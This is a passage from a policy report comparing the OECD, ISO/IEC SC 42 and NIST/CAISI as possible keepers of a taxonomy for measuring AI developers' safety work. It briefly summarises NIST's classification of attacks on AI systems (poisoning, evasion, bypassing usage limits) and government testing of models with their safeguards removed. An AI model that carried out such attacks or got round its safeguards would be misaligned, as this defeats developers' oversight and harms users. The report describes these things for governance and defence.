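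If the OECD only added a space for headcount to question 28, the invented developer from the first section could enter all 300 people in its broadest count of safety staff, or 30% of its researchers. It could also count any of its 700 capabilities researchers who make the model's answers more accurate or consistent, since the OECD gives accuracy and consistency as examples of "system performance and outcomes". If 200 of them did such work, the developer could report 500 people, or half its research staff, without making a false entry. Staff who clean training data or stop a coding agent from crashing could raise the total further, under "data quality" or "reliability".

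The ticks alone hide scale completely, because a company with one interpretability researcher ticks the same box as a company with 150.

The list suits the framework's wider purpose. For example, RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, files reports, and an inaccurate model may well be unsafe for a transport operator. The list would be a problem only if someone added up the boxes and called the total safety spending.

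Version 2.0 added "System performance and outcomes" to the list and removed the mention of fairness. Developers would benefit if product quality counted, and IT Brief Australia reports that one of them, Microsoft, worked in the informal OECD-led task force that developed version 2.0. This falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, which would require evidence that a company pushed for the new box. Companies had little reason to push for it because the boxes have no amounts attached. If the OECD started asking for amounts, they would have much more reason to want the box, but it would already be on the form.

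The OECD asks about resources in one place, an optional line at the end of section 3 (on transparency) that invites organisations to estimate the staff time and annual expenses that go into "compliance activities". The form doesn't define the term, which could cover filling in this questionnaire, meeting legal duties, or everything in the section. On any of these readings, the figure would mostly cover lawyers and policy staff and exclude most alignment researchers. A company that halved its safety research and doubled its legal department would report a higher number. Still, the line is a useful precedent because it shows that a question about staff and money can survive a drafting process that included a large developer.

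### What studies of the reports found

Comparability was one of the aims from the beginning. The OECD promised on its *G7 reporting framework* page that the results would make it easier to compare how companies reduce risk, and Business at OECD, which represents companies there, supported this aim. Three studies of the 2025 reports suggest that they provided rather little comparability.

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* covered 20 organisations and identified which practices were common. For example, the OECD (2025) reported that few organisations beyond some large firms used watermarks and similar tools, a finding that needs only a yes or no from each company. Disclosure also varied with the type of business. According to *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*, companies that sell to consumers publish documents about their models, while those that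 sell to other businesses disclose information mainly in contracts. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, partly attributed the wide variance in answers to the unstructured form. Version 2.0 deals with some of that, but the part of question 28 that could reveal scale is still free text.

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations to report and presented their findings at a meeting of companies and other interested groups in June 2025. Their article on the OECD's website, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, notes that organisations often use words like "safety" and "robustness" differently, and proposes a shared glossary that draws on the OECD and other international sources. This is close to proposing a taxonomy, but a glossary would be easier to write because it only has to define safety, and companies could still decide which of their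 projects qualify.

At the same meeting, the researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports, and several participants strongly objected. They feared that simple rankings would discourage companies from taking part and encourage reporting for the sake of appearances. The objection would apply more strongly to spending figures, because journalists could easily rank companies by percentage even if the OECD didn't. However, the interviews covered mostly Japanese companies and four American ones, all of which had chosen to report, so they can't show what it would take to bring in a company that had refused.

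Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) carried out the broadest of the three studies, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, which has the same title as the Tokyo article. They read all 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework or worked for developers, deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use) and civil society groups. Thirteen of the 24 organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed that with material on particular models, and one took a more model-specific approach. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest took mixed or other approaches. A third relied heavily on links to other documents. Bogen and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to compare companies or follow one over time, especially when the linked pages change, as Anthropic's hub presumably does.

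They also found few numbers of any kind. Organisations described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Spending figures would have the same problem of mixing current and planned work. A company that had approved 50 new safety posts and filled ten could report either number unless the question specified which.

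The companies under the most public scrutiny could most easily have given details, but they sometimes gave fewer and sent readers to their own policy documents instead. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies may resist stronger comparison if it would expose gaps between them and their peers. Bogen and colleagues recommended clearer guidance for each type of organisation, a mix of structured and open questions, and some quantitative measures. Version 2.0, which came out four months later, has separate guidance for model developers, application developers and deployers, and mixes tick-boxes with text. The OECD did not add a measure of how much safety work anyone does.

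### Which developers still report

By 30 November 2026 the OECD's site listed 35 reports dated 2026, up from 25 dated 2025. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year and had no organisation on the 2025 list. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere filed reports, and Google appears to have filed one too. Many of the others, such as a preparatory school in South Korea, don't train frontier models and would have no frontier safety spending to report.

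The missing reports matter more for this purpose. Amazon filed in October 2025 and pledged to use version 2.0, but has no report dated 2026. Mistral AI, the leading French developer, also pledged but hasn't filed. Meta and xAI appear in neither year's list. About 20 of the more than 50 organisations that pledged at the launch had filed by the end of November. Similarly, Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations in the task force that informed the original framework had submitted a report, although some may have had little AI development to report on.

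So the OECD has not reached far beyond the Forum's members. Five of the Forum's six members have filed at least once, and every American frontier developer on the OECD's list is a Forum member. The list includes no Chinese developers. Under the eligibility rules that Bogen and colleagues describe, an organisation must come from a member of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or from a country that has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China does not qualify.

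### What the OECD knows about counting research

The best argument for the OECD is its separate work on the *Frascati Manual*, the international guide to measuring research and development. A working party of national experts on science and technology statistics maintains the manual. Experts met to discuss the first edition in 1963, and the current edition, the seventh, dates from 2015. China and many other countries outside the OECD also follow it, so an OECD definition can spread well beyond the organisation's members if statisticians find it useful.

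Under the manual, an activity counts as research and development only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. The manual also gives rules for doubtful cases, which a taxonomy of safety work would need too. For example, clinical trials of a new drug before approval normally count as research, but trials that continue after the drug is on sale count only if they lead to a further scientific advance. A similar rule could settle how to treat the monitoring of a model after release. A team that reviews flagged conversations would count as doing safety research only if it used them to discover a new kind of failure.

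The *Frascati Manual* also separates the money an organisation spends on its own research from the money it gives others to do research. If a developer gave $1 million to the Forum's AI Safety Fund, the developer would report it as outside funding, and the laboratory that received the grant would report the spending. Anyone adding up the industry's own research would count the $1 million once or not at all, depending on the question, and the developer couldn't report it as work by its own staff. The manual has rules for counting staff too, in full-time equivalents.

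Some of this experience wouldn't transfer, because much safety work isn't research in the manual's sense. Running a misuse filter every day is closer to operating a factory's safety equipment, and guarding a data centre isn't research at all. The OECD would have to write new definitions for that work or restrict the taxonomy to research. Restricting it would sharply cut the invented developer's figure and probably annoy companies that have spent heavily on safeguards.

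Confidentiality is a bigger difference. National statistical offices usually collect research figures under laws that protect each company's answers, and they publish totals for a country or an industry. Most frontier developers are American, so a table of safety research by country would have one large entry for the United States and several very small ones. Readers want to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, but statisticians are trained to keep published tables from revealing any one company's figures. The companies would have to consent to having their individual figures published.

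The OECD's statisticians would also need AI safety specialists from outside to judge what a team's work was for.

The OECD released the second version of the HAIP questionnaire less than 16 months after the first, whereas 13 years passed between the last two editions of the *Frascati Manual*. The faster pace is better for a field where methods change every year, but the OECD managed it partly because little depended on the results. If an investor or a regulator used the figures, every change to a definition would need more consultation, and the time between versions would probably fall somewhere between these two intervals.

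### Who would have to agree

The OECD takes formal decisions by mutual agreement. A member can abstain and let the others go ahead, but a member that votes against a decision can block it. An agreed definition therefore carries unusual weight, because every member government has either accepted it or abstained. The same rule lets a government protect its companies by blocking a definition or making it so general that every company can accept it, and the United States has by far the most companies to protect.

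The questionnaire may not need to pass that test. An informal task force developed version 2.0, and G7 ministers welcomed it afterwards. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports that the ministers planned discussions between the French presidency, the OECD and members of the Network, the group of government AI institutes. A new question on staffing could probably be added to the form through the same informal process. But it would have little backing beyond the G7's approval, and the next presidency could lose interest in it.

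An informal process is also easier for companies to influence. The OECD says it was "informed by leading AI developers" when it helped the G7 develop the framework, and large developers tested the pilot. That was sensible for a voluntary questionnaire, because companies know which questions they can answer. Academics, civil society groups and governments also contributed. But a task force that decides whether "system performance" counts as safety would need the same safeguards as the Forum, including published reasons for its decisions and outside members with a vote. If governments held some of those votes, they would share responsibility for the outcome, an arrangement the Forum cannot currently offer.

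### A question that could yield comparable figures

The OECD could add a short question for model developers only. Version 2.0 already marks each question with the kinds of organisation it suits, and it recommends the one on training data to model developers alone, so the Korean school could skip this one as well. The wording might be:

*In your last financial year, what percentage of research staff time, in full-time equivalents, went to each line below? Include contractors, leave out unfilled posts, and count each hour once.*

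The invented developer would fill it in like this:

| Line | What belongs there | Share of research staff |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | Research on keeping models to their intended aims and on how they work inside | 6% |
| Misuse safeguards | Building and testing filters and other limits on dangerous use | 5% |
| Security | Protecting models and research systems from theft or tampering | 10% |
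| Dual-use research | Work with both a safety purpose and a product purpose, including training from human feedback | 9% |
| All other research | Capabilities, including accuracy and consistency | 70% |

The second developer in the first section would enter 15% on the alignment line, so readers would see that it leads the first. A reader who thinks security should count can add each developer's security figure, which is 10 points for the first. The form doesn't need a total, and neither company gets to choose one. Percentages also reveal less than headcounts or budgets would, which matters as long as the OECD publishes everything it receives.

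People would still argue about what belongs on the dual-use line. One possible rule is to put a project's time there if the document that approved it gives a product reason as well as a safety reason. Statisticians use a related idea when they sort government research budgets by purpose, such as health or defence. Companies would soon learn to write approval documents that mention only safety, so someone would need to compare a sample of them with what the teams went on to do.

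Companies could use a second column to report the share of their research computing power that goes to each line. This would capture safety work that AI agents have taken over from staff, and it would show if a company kept a large safety team but gave it very little computing power. Because computing power is hard to divide by purpose, the OECD might sensibly start with staff and add this column a year later.

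Before publishing any figures, the OECD could test the definitions at little cost. It could write descriptions of 20 projects, some deliberately hard to classify, and ask the developers that already file reports and a few independent safety researchers to assign each one to a category. If four companies put the same project in four different categories, the definitions need work. If the companies agree with one another but not with the independent researchers, the likely cause is that the companies share an interest in reading the definitions generously.

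Companies could still leave the question blank. The OECD has some leverage, because it now recognises participating organisations under a HAIP Brand and could reserve the brand for developers that answer. That leverage may be weak, because the brand is worth little to companies that are content not to take part, as Amazon, Meta and xAI seem to be. The brand might matter more if governments counted a good report in a company's favour when awarding contracts, as Bogen and colleagues suggest.

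They also recommend that organisations disclose which parts of a report were independently audited, by whom, when, and what the auditor found. The table above could include one more row for the auditor's name and the number of projects sampled. The OECD wouldn't have to audit the figures itself, but it would have to stop publishing audited and unaudited figures without distinguishing them.

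## Could ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 write the taxonomy as an international standard?

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, writes the kind of precise text an auditor needs to check a developer's safety figures. Outside auditors already certify companies under one of its standards. China takes part in the committee's work, but the Frontier Model Forum and the OECD have no Chinese members.

### Who belongs, and who chooses the experts

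ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating members, which must vote, and 26 observers, which may comment. A 2019 list from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 included only 22 participating members. Each member is one country's standards body, such as ANSI in the United States or SAC in China. ANSI also runs the secretariat, which circulates drafts and organises votes. The chair, Wael William Diab, also comes from ANSI, and his term runs until the end of 2027, according to ISO.

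The national bodies choose the experts who write the standards, more than 800 people in all. ANSI's *National experts sought for new standards committee on artificial intelligence* (2018) was a public call for American experts. The rules of ISO/IEC (2026) require each national body to take account of all relevant interests in its country, but largely let it decide how. The experts join a working group in a personal capacity, and the group drafts by consensus. Countries then vote on the draft, with one vote each. An AI developer therefore has no vote at any stage, but its employees can be among the experts who write the draft.

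### From proposal to publication

The ISO/IEC Directives are the rulebook for this process, and the current edition took effect on 5 October 2026. A national body could propose the taxonomy. So could the OECD, which has a liaison status that lets it propose work, and which has already proposed one project that SC 42 took on. The proposal would then go through these stages:

| Stage | What it takes to pass | Time for votes or comments |
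|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of participating members voting, with at least five naming experts | 12 weeks (8 if shortened) |
| Working draft | Consensus in the working group | No fixed period |
| Committee draft | Consensus among participating members, as judged by the chair | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Enquiry | Two-thirds of participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
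| Final approval | The same as for the enquiry | 6 weeks |

Abstentions don't count, nor do negative votes submitted without reasons. If the draft goes through each stage once in the standard time, the votes and consultations take 38 weeks, and the drafting between them usually takes much longer. ISO and IEC now cancel any project that hasn't reached final approval after 36 months, though an international standard can get one extension of up to a year. If SC 42 accepted the taxonomy as a project in April 2027, it would have until April 2030 to reach the final vote, or until April 2031 with the full extension.

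The committee also sets a date until which it expects the standard to stay unchanged. From May 2027, these dates will replace ISO's periodic reviews (ISO, 2026). The date can be up to five years ahead for a first edition, and up to 12 years ahead each time the committee later confirms the standard. SC 42 could start revising the taxonomy sooner, but the revision would need new drafts and new votes.

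One government would find it harder to block a text under these thresholds than under the OECD's rule of mutual agreement. If all 49 participating members voted at the enquiry stage, 17 would have to vote against the taxonomy to defeat it on the two-thirds rule. The United States couldn't defeat it alone if American companies disliked the definitions, but those companies wouldn't have to use the standard unless a law or contract required it.

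### Two quicker formats

SC 42 could instead publish a technical specification, a format meant for subjects that are still developing. The proposal needs the same initial support, but the working draft can then go straight to a single eight-week ballot, where it needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members who vote. That cuts the minimum voting time from 38 weeks to 20. A specification can contain requirements, so an auditor could still use it. However, observers cannot vote on a specification, and in 2019 they included Kenya, the Philippines and South Africa. The Directives also allow competing specifications that take different approaches, which would defeat the purpose of a shared taxonomy.

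A publicly available specification is faster still, because SC 42 can adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published. The chair can start the eight-week ballot, and a simple majority of the participating members voting is enough to approve the document. If the OECD published definitions of safety work in the style of its *Frascati Manual*, SC 42 could turn them into an ISO document within a few months. It could do the same with definitions from the Frontier Model Forum, which would give the Forum's member companies an ISO label for a text that no outsider had helped to write. A publicly available specification lasts at most six years, after which the committee must convert it into another kind of document or let it lapse.

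### What SC 42 knows how to define

ISO/IEC 22989 is SC 42's standard on AI concepts and terms. Work on it began in 2018, the year the committee first met, and ISO and IEC published it in 2022, so agreeing on a vocabulary took about four years. The standard defines robustness, for example, as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. This definition is clear, but it describes a property of a system and not the purpose of the work, so it can't be used to separate safety research from work that makes a product more reliable.

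ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to what a taxonomy needs. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as assessing risks and assigning responsibilities. Its controls include documenting the people and computing resources behind an AI system. A certified company should therefore have some of the records it would need to report its safety spending, although the standard doesn't require it to record how much of those resources goes to safety. ISO was already publicising the approach in November 2021, and the standard came out in December 2023, so it took at least two years.

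In July 2025, SC 42 added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the firms that audit companies against 42001. These audits give SC 42 its clearest advantage over the Forum and the OECD. A company that wants a 42001 certificate has to satisfy an auditor who must meet a published standard, whereas the OECD publishes whatever companies submit.

The European Commission has judged 42001 unsuitable for meeting the EU AI Act's rules on quality management. One objection, shared by the chair of the European AI standards committee, was that 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products. The focus on organisations would be an advantage for a taxonomy of safety work, because the share of staff working on safety is a fact about an organisation.

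No SC 42 project appears to deal with safety research effort or spending. By September 2025 the committee had published 40 standards and had 61 projects under way. The new projects covered topics such as incident reporting, testing, risks in generative AI and a taxonomy of language-processing systems. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists no project on research staff, budgets or computing power devoted to safety.

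SC 42's technical expertise is also some distance from frontier safety research. One joint group works on functional safety, such as making sure a control system shuts down a machine when a part fails. In September 2025 SC 42 published a specification on explainability and interpretability, which does overlap with alignment research. But one working group lists a "potential AGI related topic" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people at most mental work) among its plans for five or more years ahead. Roberts (2025) found significant ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when to do it, and who should do it. SC 42 could probably write good rules now for counting full-time equivalents and contractors. But it seems to have few people who could decide whether a particular interpretability project is safety research, so it would need to recruit more.

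### One vote per country

SC 42 has a stronger claim to input legitimacy than the Forum or the OECD. The United States, China, India and many European countries all take part, and Luxembourg's vote counts as much as China's. A Chinese expert leads the working group on computational methods. If Chinese developers ever reported safety spending, they would be more likely to accept definitions their own standards body had voted on than ones from a G7 questionnaire.

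Some parts of the procedure are good too. The committee has to respond to every comment on a draft, and members can appeal against decisions. One country can't hold up a draft indefinitely, because under the Directives sustained opposition is not a veto. However, outsiders can't easily follow the discussion, because the working documents require a login.

About a third of the member countries are developing countries, but few of them hold leading positions. People from national bodies outside the rich countries hold two of the 19 officer posts in the business plan. One is from China, and the other is from South Africa and represents another ISO committee in a joint group. The United States and Ireland have four posts each. Participation also takes money and time. A participating member can be moved to observer status if it misses a ballot, or if it skips two meetings in a row and has no experts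 at work. Many poorer countries also have few specialists in frontier AI to send.

Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and the Partnership on AI (a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups) can nominate experts and propose projects but cannot vote. According to the European Commission, the EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for standards work across all industries, and groups like it still struggle to contribute at international level. A single AI company could spend that much on a few standards specialists.

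Readers of an ISO taxonomy might also have to pay for it, because ISO and its members sell most of their standards. ISO shows terms and definitions free online, but a journalist who wanted to see why a company had counted its misuse filters might have to buy the full text. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing certain European standards that form part of EU law, but that ruling doesn't cover an ordinary ISO standard. ISO and IEC could make the taxonomy free, and they would need to for the public to be able to check companies' figures.

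### Who writes the drafts

Nobody seems to have published a recent count of SC 42's experts by employer. The best available account is *Bias baked in* (2025) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. *Bias baked in* identified the chair of SC 42 as a vice-president in Huawei's research arm, and found working-group leaders from Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia, as well as a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. It found named editors for seven ISO/IEC standards, six of which had an editor from a company. Unnamed participants in both European and international work told the group that the international meetings were almost entirely big technology companies. That is their impression, but it fits a 2004 study of ISO as a whole, in which industry and consultants made up half of participants and non-governmental organisations 3%.

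SC 42 lists its officers only by national body. It lists the chair under the United States and doesn't mention Huawei. The leader of the group on foundational standards, which might well be assigned the taxonomy, is listed under Ireland, but Corporate Europe Observatory identifies the same person as a Microsoft employee who edited ISO/IEC 42001. Giving each country one vote protects well against a powerful government, but a company with offices in many countries can take part in several national delegations.

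The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argued in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that influence over international standards depends on hearing about proposals early and speaking effectively, and that countries with well-coordinated national systems do both better. They were mainly comparing Europe with the more fragmented United States, but a multinational with staff on several national committees has a similar advantage.

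More detailed membership figures are available for CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards to support the EU AI Act. JTC 21 has its own members and procedures, so its figures don't describe SC 42. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who appeared to belong to JTC 21. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55%. Another 16% came from academia and think tanks, and 9% from civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every membership, and the Commission told it that more than 200 experts were involved.

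JTC 21's own survey suggests the opposite. The committee sent its experts a questionnaire in March 2025, and according to the European Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The results may differ because the other count relied on public profiles. The two may also classify people differently, since a self-employed consultant could be an independent in the survey and a consultant in the other count. Neither source shows how many of the independents had technology companies as clients.

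The Commission defended industry's central role by saying that the work needs technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. JTC 21's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for a list of participants, but the committee's chair at the time accepted that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profits. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) also lists an imbalance of participation and influence in standards committees as a problem. An anonymous expert described seeing people from seven countries voice much the same opinion, then realising that "they all have the same line manager".

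None of this would meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The nearest thing to evidence of an outcome comes from one unnamed member of both committees, who claimed that lobbying often kept ISO/IEC standards as recommendations when they could have been requirements. A taxonomy weakened in this way would advise that companies "should" separate dual-use research from the rest. A company could then report one large safety figure and still claim to follow the standard. SC 42 could reduce the risk by publishing the employer and main clients of everyone who drafts the taxonomy.

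### Can a consensus standard keep up?

JTC 21 also offers recent evidence of how long standards take. The Commission asked for its standards in May 2023. Euronews (2025) reported that they would miss their August 2025 date and arrive in 2026. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, about three and a half years after the request. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) described a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments. Both measures save time by giving most participants less say, which is a drawback in a process whose legitimacy depends on consensus.

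In *What happened*, Smith blamed the delay on the complexity of the work, the effort of building consensus in a large and diverse committee, and requirements that no existing international standard covered. More than 300 experts from 24 countries attended one 2025 meeting, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. SC 42 should be able to write a single taxonomy faster, because JTC 21 had several dozen items to handle and had to match its standards to a law. But JTC 21 also had trouble with definitions. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a dispute over whether to reuse ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. A dispute over whether training from human feedback counts as safety could easily last as long, because companies would have more at stake.

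Even a two-year project would be slow for this field, because AI agents could make headcounts a poor measure of safety work before SC 42 finished its rules for counting staff. The OECD replaced its whole questionnaire in less than two years.

Doubtful cases would come up more often than revisions. The 2026 Directives would help with these, because they introduced a procedure in which a working group has four weeks to answer a request for clarification it has accepted, and ISO or IEC posts the answer online. This is close to the published rulings that a taxonomy needs, but a clarification can't add or change a requirement, so it couldn't settle a case that the text doesn't cover. The working group answering a company's question might also include a competitor's employees. An auditor could submit the question without naming the company, but there are so few frontier developers that people might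 guess which one it was.

If the taxonomy needs frequent changes, SC 42 could ask for a maintenance agency, a separate body that updates a standard with the authority ISO and IEC delegate to it. The standard could then hold the parts that change slowly, such as the unit of measurement, the base for percentages and the rule against counting anyone twice. The agency would keep the list of research areas and worked examples up to date. The management boards of ISO and IEC would appoint the agency's members on SC 42's proposal, so the boards could insist on current safety researchers and keep developers' employees and consultants to a minority. If the boards didn't, the companies with the most people on SC 42 could end up deciding the doubtful cases as well.

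## Could NIST and CAISI maintain it from inside the US government?

NIST, the US standards agency, can publish a definition without a vote by 49 countries. Its staff write the drafts, invite comments from anyone and decide the final text. NIST is part of the Commerce Department and has no power to regulate AI companies, so a developer could ignore a NIST taxonomy unless a law or contract required its use.

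CAISI is a small centre within NIST that tests advanced AI models. A March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026) shows it as separate from the Information Technology Laboratory, an older part of the agency that writes most of its AI guidelines and vocabulary. A taxonomy of safety work would need both, because the laboratory has experience writing definitions and CAISI deals with frontier developers.

### How NIST writes a shared vocabulary

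NIST usually asks the public for information, issues a draft, collects comments for a month or two and then revises the text. It did this for its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to finding and reducing the harms an AI system could cause. It asked for information in July 2021, published a concept paper that December and full drafts in March and August 2022, and finished in January 2023. The process took 18 months, half the time SC 42 normally allows for a project to reach its final vote. Foreign companies could comment too, and the finished text is free.

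The agency's closest precedent for a taxonomy of safety work is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2), which classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage at which the attack happens. In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the model's training data. In an evasion attack, someone alters the model's input after training, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign so that a car's model misclassifies it.

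NIST issued the first draft of its taxonomy in October 2019, a reworked draft in March 2023 and a final version in January 2024. It published a new edition in March 2025, adding a class for attacks that bypass a developer's limits on how people may use its model. The first edition took more than four years, which is slow, but 14 months is a good pace for a revision. By comparison, the Frontier Model Forum had not revised either of its taxonomies after 19 months.

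Two authors worked for Robust Intelligence, a company that sold protection against such attacks. The others included a university professor and, for the 2025 edition, staff from the British and American government institutes. Company authors were less of a worry than they would be for a taxonomy of safety work, because no company's reputation depends on whether an attack counts as poisoning or evasion. NIST was also able to classify the attacks from published papers, without seeing companies' project files. It would need outside help to collect figures from companies, since the National Science Foundation is responsible for the official US surveys of company research.

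### Do companies use what NIST writes?

Companies adopt voluntary NIST documents. Microsoft arranged much of its 2024 report on responsible AI around the Risk Management Framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). A 2025 Texas law makes substantial compliance with NIST's guide to applying the framework to generative AI part of a possible legal defence. But the framework describes a way of working, and NIST issues no certificate, so a company can say it follows the framework without anyone checking. A company would find it harder to adopt a definition of safety spending that gave it an unflattering percentage.

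The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, with "safe", "secure and resilient" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate entries. Under that scheme, the invented developer from the first section couldn't count its 100 security staff or its interpretability researchers as safety staff. Most safety researchers would probably object to leaving out interpretability. NIST would therefore need to write new definitions for a taxonomy of spending.

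It is hard to tell how much companies' comments change a NIST draft. The best test is the guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, which has had two public drafts, in July 2024 and January 2025. The second put more weight on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, and gave more attention to openly released models and to other companies in the supply chain. Developers tend to like the marginal-risk approach, and several of the Forum's members use a version of it in their own frameworks. But supporters of open models and some academics favour it too, and NIST does not appear to have published a record linking each change to a comment, so the evidence can't show whether the Forum or any one developer changed the draft. For a taxonomy, NIST could publish a log of every comment that led it to change a category's boundary, with the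 commenter's employer.

The second draft came out five days before the change of president. NIST listed no final version among CAISI's news items. The latest item was about a model evaluation from April 2026.

### From Safety Institute to CAISI

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, set up after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. NIST said at the time that the institute's purpose was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI. President Trump scrapped Biden's order on his first day back in office, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

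Lutnick also gave it a new list of tasks, which the House Science Committee (2026) set out in a briefing for a hearing. CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing and research, and to make voluntary agreements with companies. It was also to evaluate American and "adversary" systems, and to test for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. By March 2026 its five focus areas, according to NIST, were:

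- the adoption of AI across the US economy
- an international environment that favours American AI
- competition with China
- the secure deployment of American AI
- the protection of American AI from adversaries

None of them mentions safety, but Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued that the institute's core mission would continue under the new name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He has largely been right about testing. CAISI still tests models for some of the most dangerous abilities, though the government now gives security and competitiveness as the reasons.

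The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most documents about it predate the change and call it CAISI.

### Its leadership, money and agreements

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, but replaced him while he was still being onboarded, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It then gave the job to Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration who had since spent nearly four years at the research non-profit MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Fall resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps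 Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). CAISI still had no permanent director in early November.

CAISI's budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. If each employee cost $250,000, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The budget is more than three times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue, but CAISI already needs it for testing models. A few more staff would be enough to write definitions, but checking the project records of half a dozen developers every year would take many more.

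The centre's main advantage is its agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit its new instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. So CAISI can handle very sensitive material. It also has a relationship with xAI, which the Forum lacks. Amazon and Meta were not among the five companies.

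These agreements cover the testing of models and don't require companies to report how many people work on safety. CAISI would have to persuade each company to add that. The government could offer an incentive through its own purchases of AI. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI systems the government is considering. If agencies asked bidders for a standard table of safety staff, a developer that wanted government contracts would have a reason to fill it in.

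But CAISI has become less open. According to ABC News, by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. That is a bad sign, because the taxonomy's maintainer would have to publish its rulings and the reasons for them.

### How much influence does industry have?

Wei and colleagues' interviewees were describing US policy, so their answers apply directly to NIST and CAISI. They named agenda-setting most often as a channel of influence, and CAISI gives companies several ways to set the agenda.

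In 2024 NIST formed a consortium of more than 200 organisations to advise the Safety Institute, including all six members of the Forum, universities and civil society groups. Members don't vote on NIST's texts, but a company with many specialists can attend more working groups than a small non-profit and hear about a draft sooner.

One example of this kind of cooperation is a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and dangerous uses, developed under a research agreement with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the idea for the partnership came out of Scale's early contact with the institute, but the government chose chemistry. Experts curated the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training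 checked them. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government has to make the final analysis and the policy decisions.

That division of labour is sensible, and letting the government pick the subject limits Scale's influence. But Scale has commercial ties to the industry it tests. Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025, four months after the partnership began. If NIST hired a contractor to draft the categories of safety work, it would need to check the contractor's owners as well as its clients.

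Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test and found that they often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was. A company that used an AI model to sort doubtful projects into safety and capability work could run into the same problem, so NIST should compare a sample of the results with human judgments.

Companies can put more direct pressure on CAISI because it depends on them to share unreleased models voluntarily. If CAISI ruled that a developer's largest "safety" team was a product team, the developer could be slower to share its next model. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but CAISI's staff would know that it could. NIST could reduce the risk by having its Information Technology Laboratory, which doesn't need early access to models for its work, make the rulings with technical advice from CAISI's researchers.

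People also move between the centre and the companies. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024, and Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, later joined Anthropic. A ban on hiring from the companies would leave CAISI with few people able to judge an interpretability project. CAISI could instead keep new recruits off cases involving a recent employer, and require a waiting period before staff joined a company they had ruled on. None of these links would meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

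### Who decides what "safety" covers?

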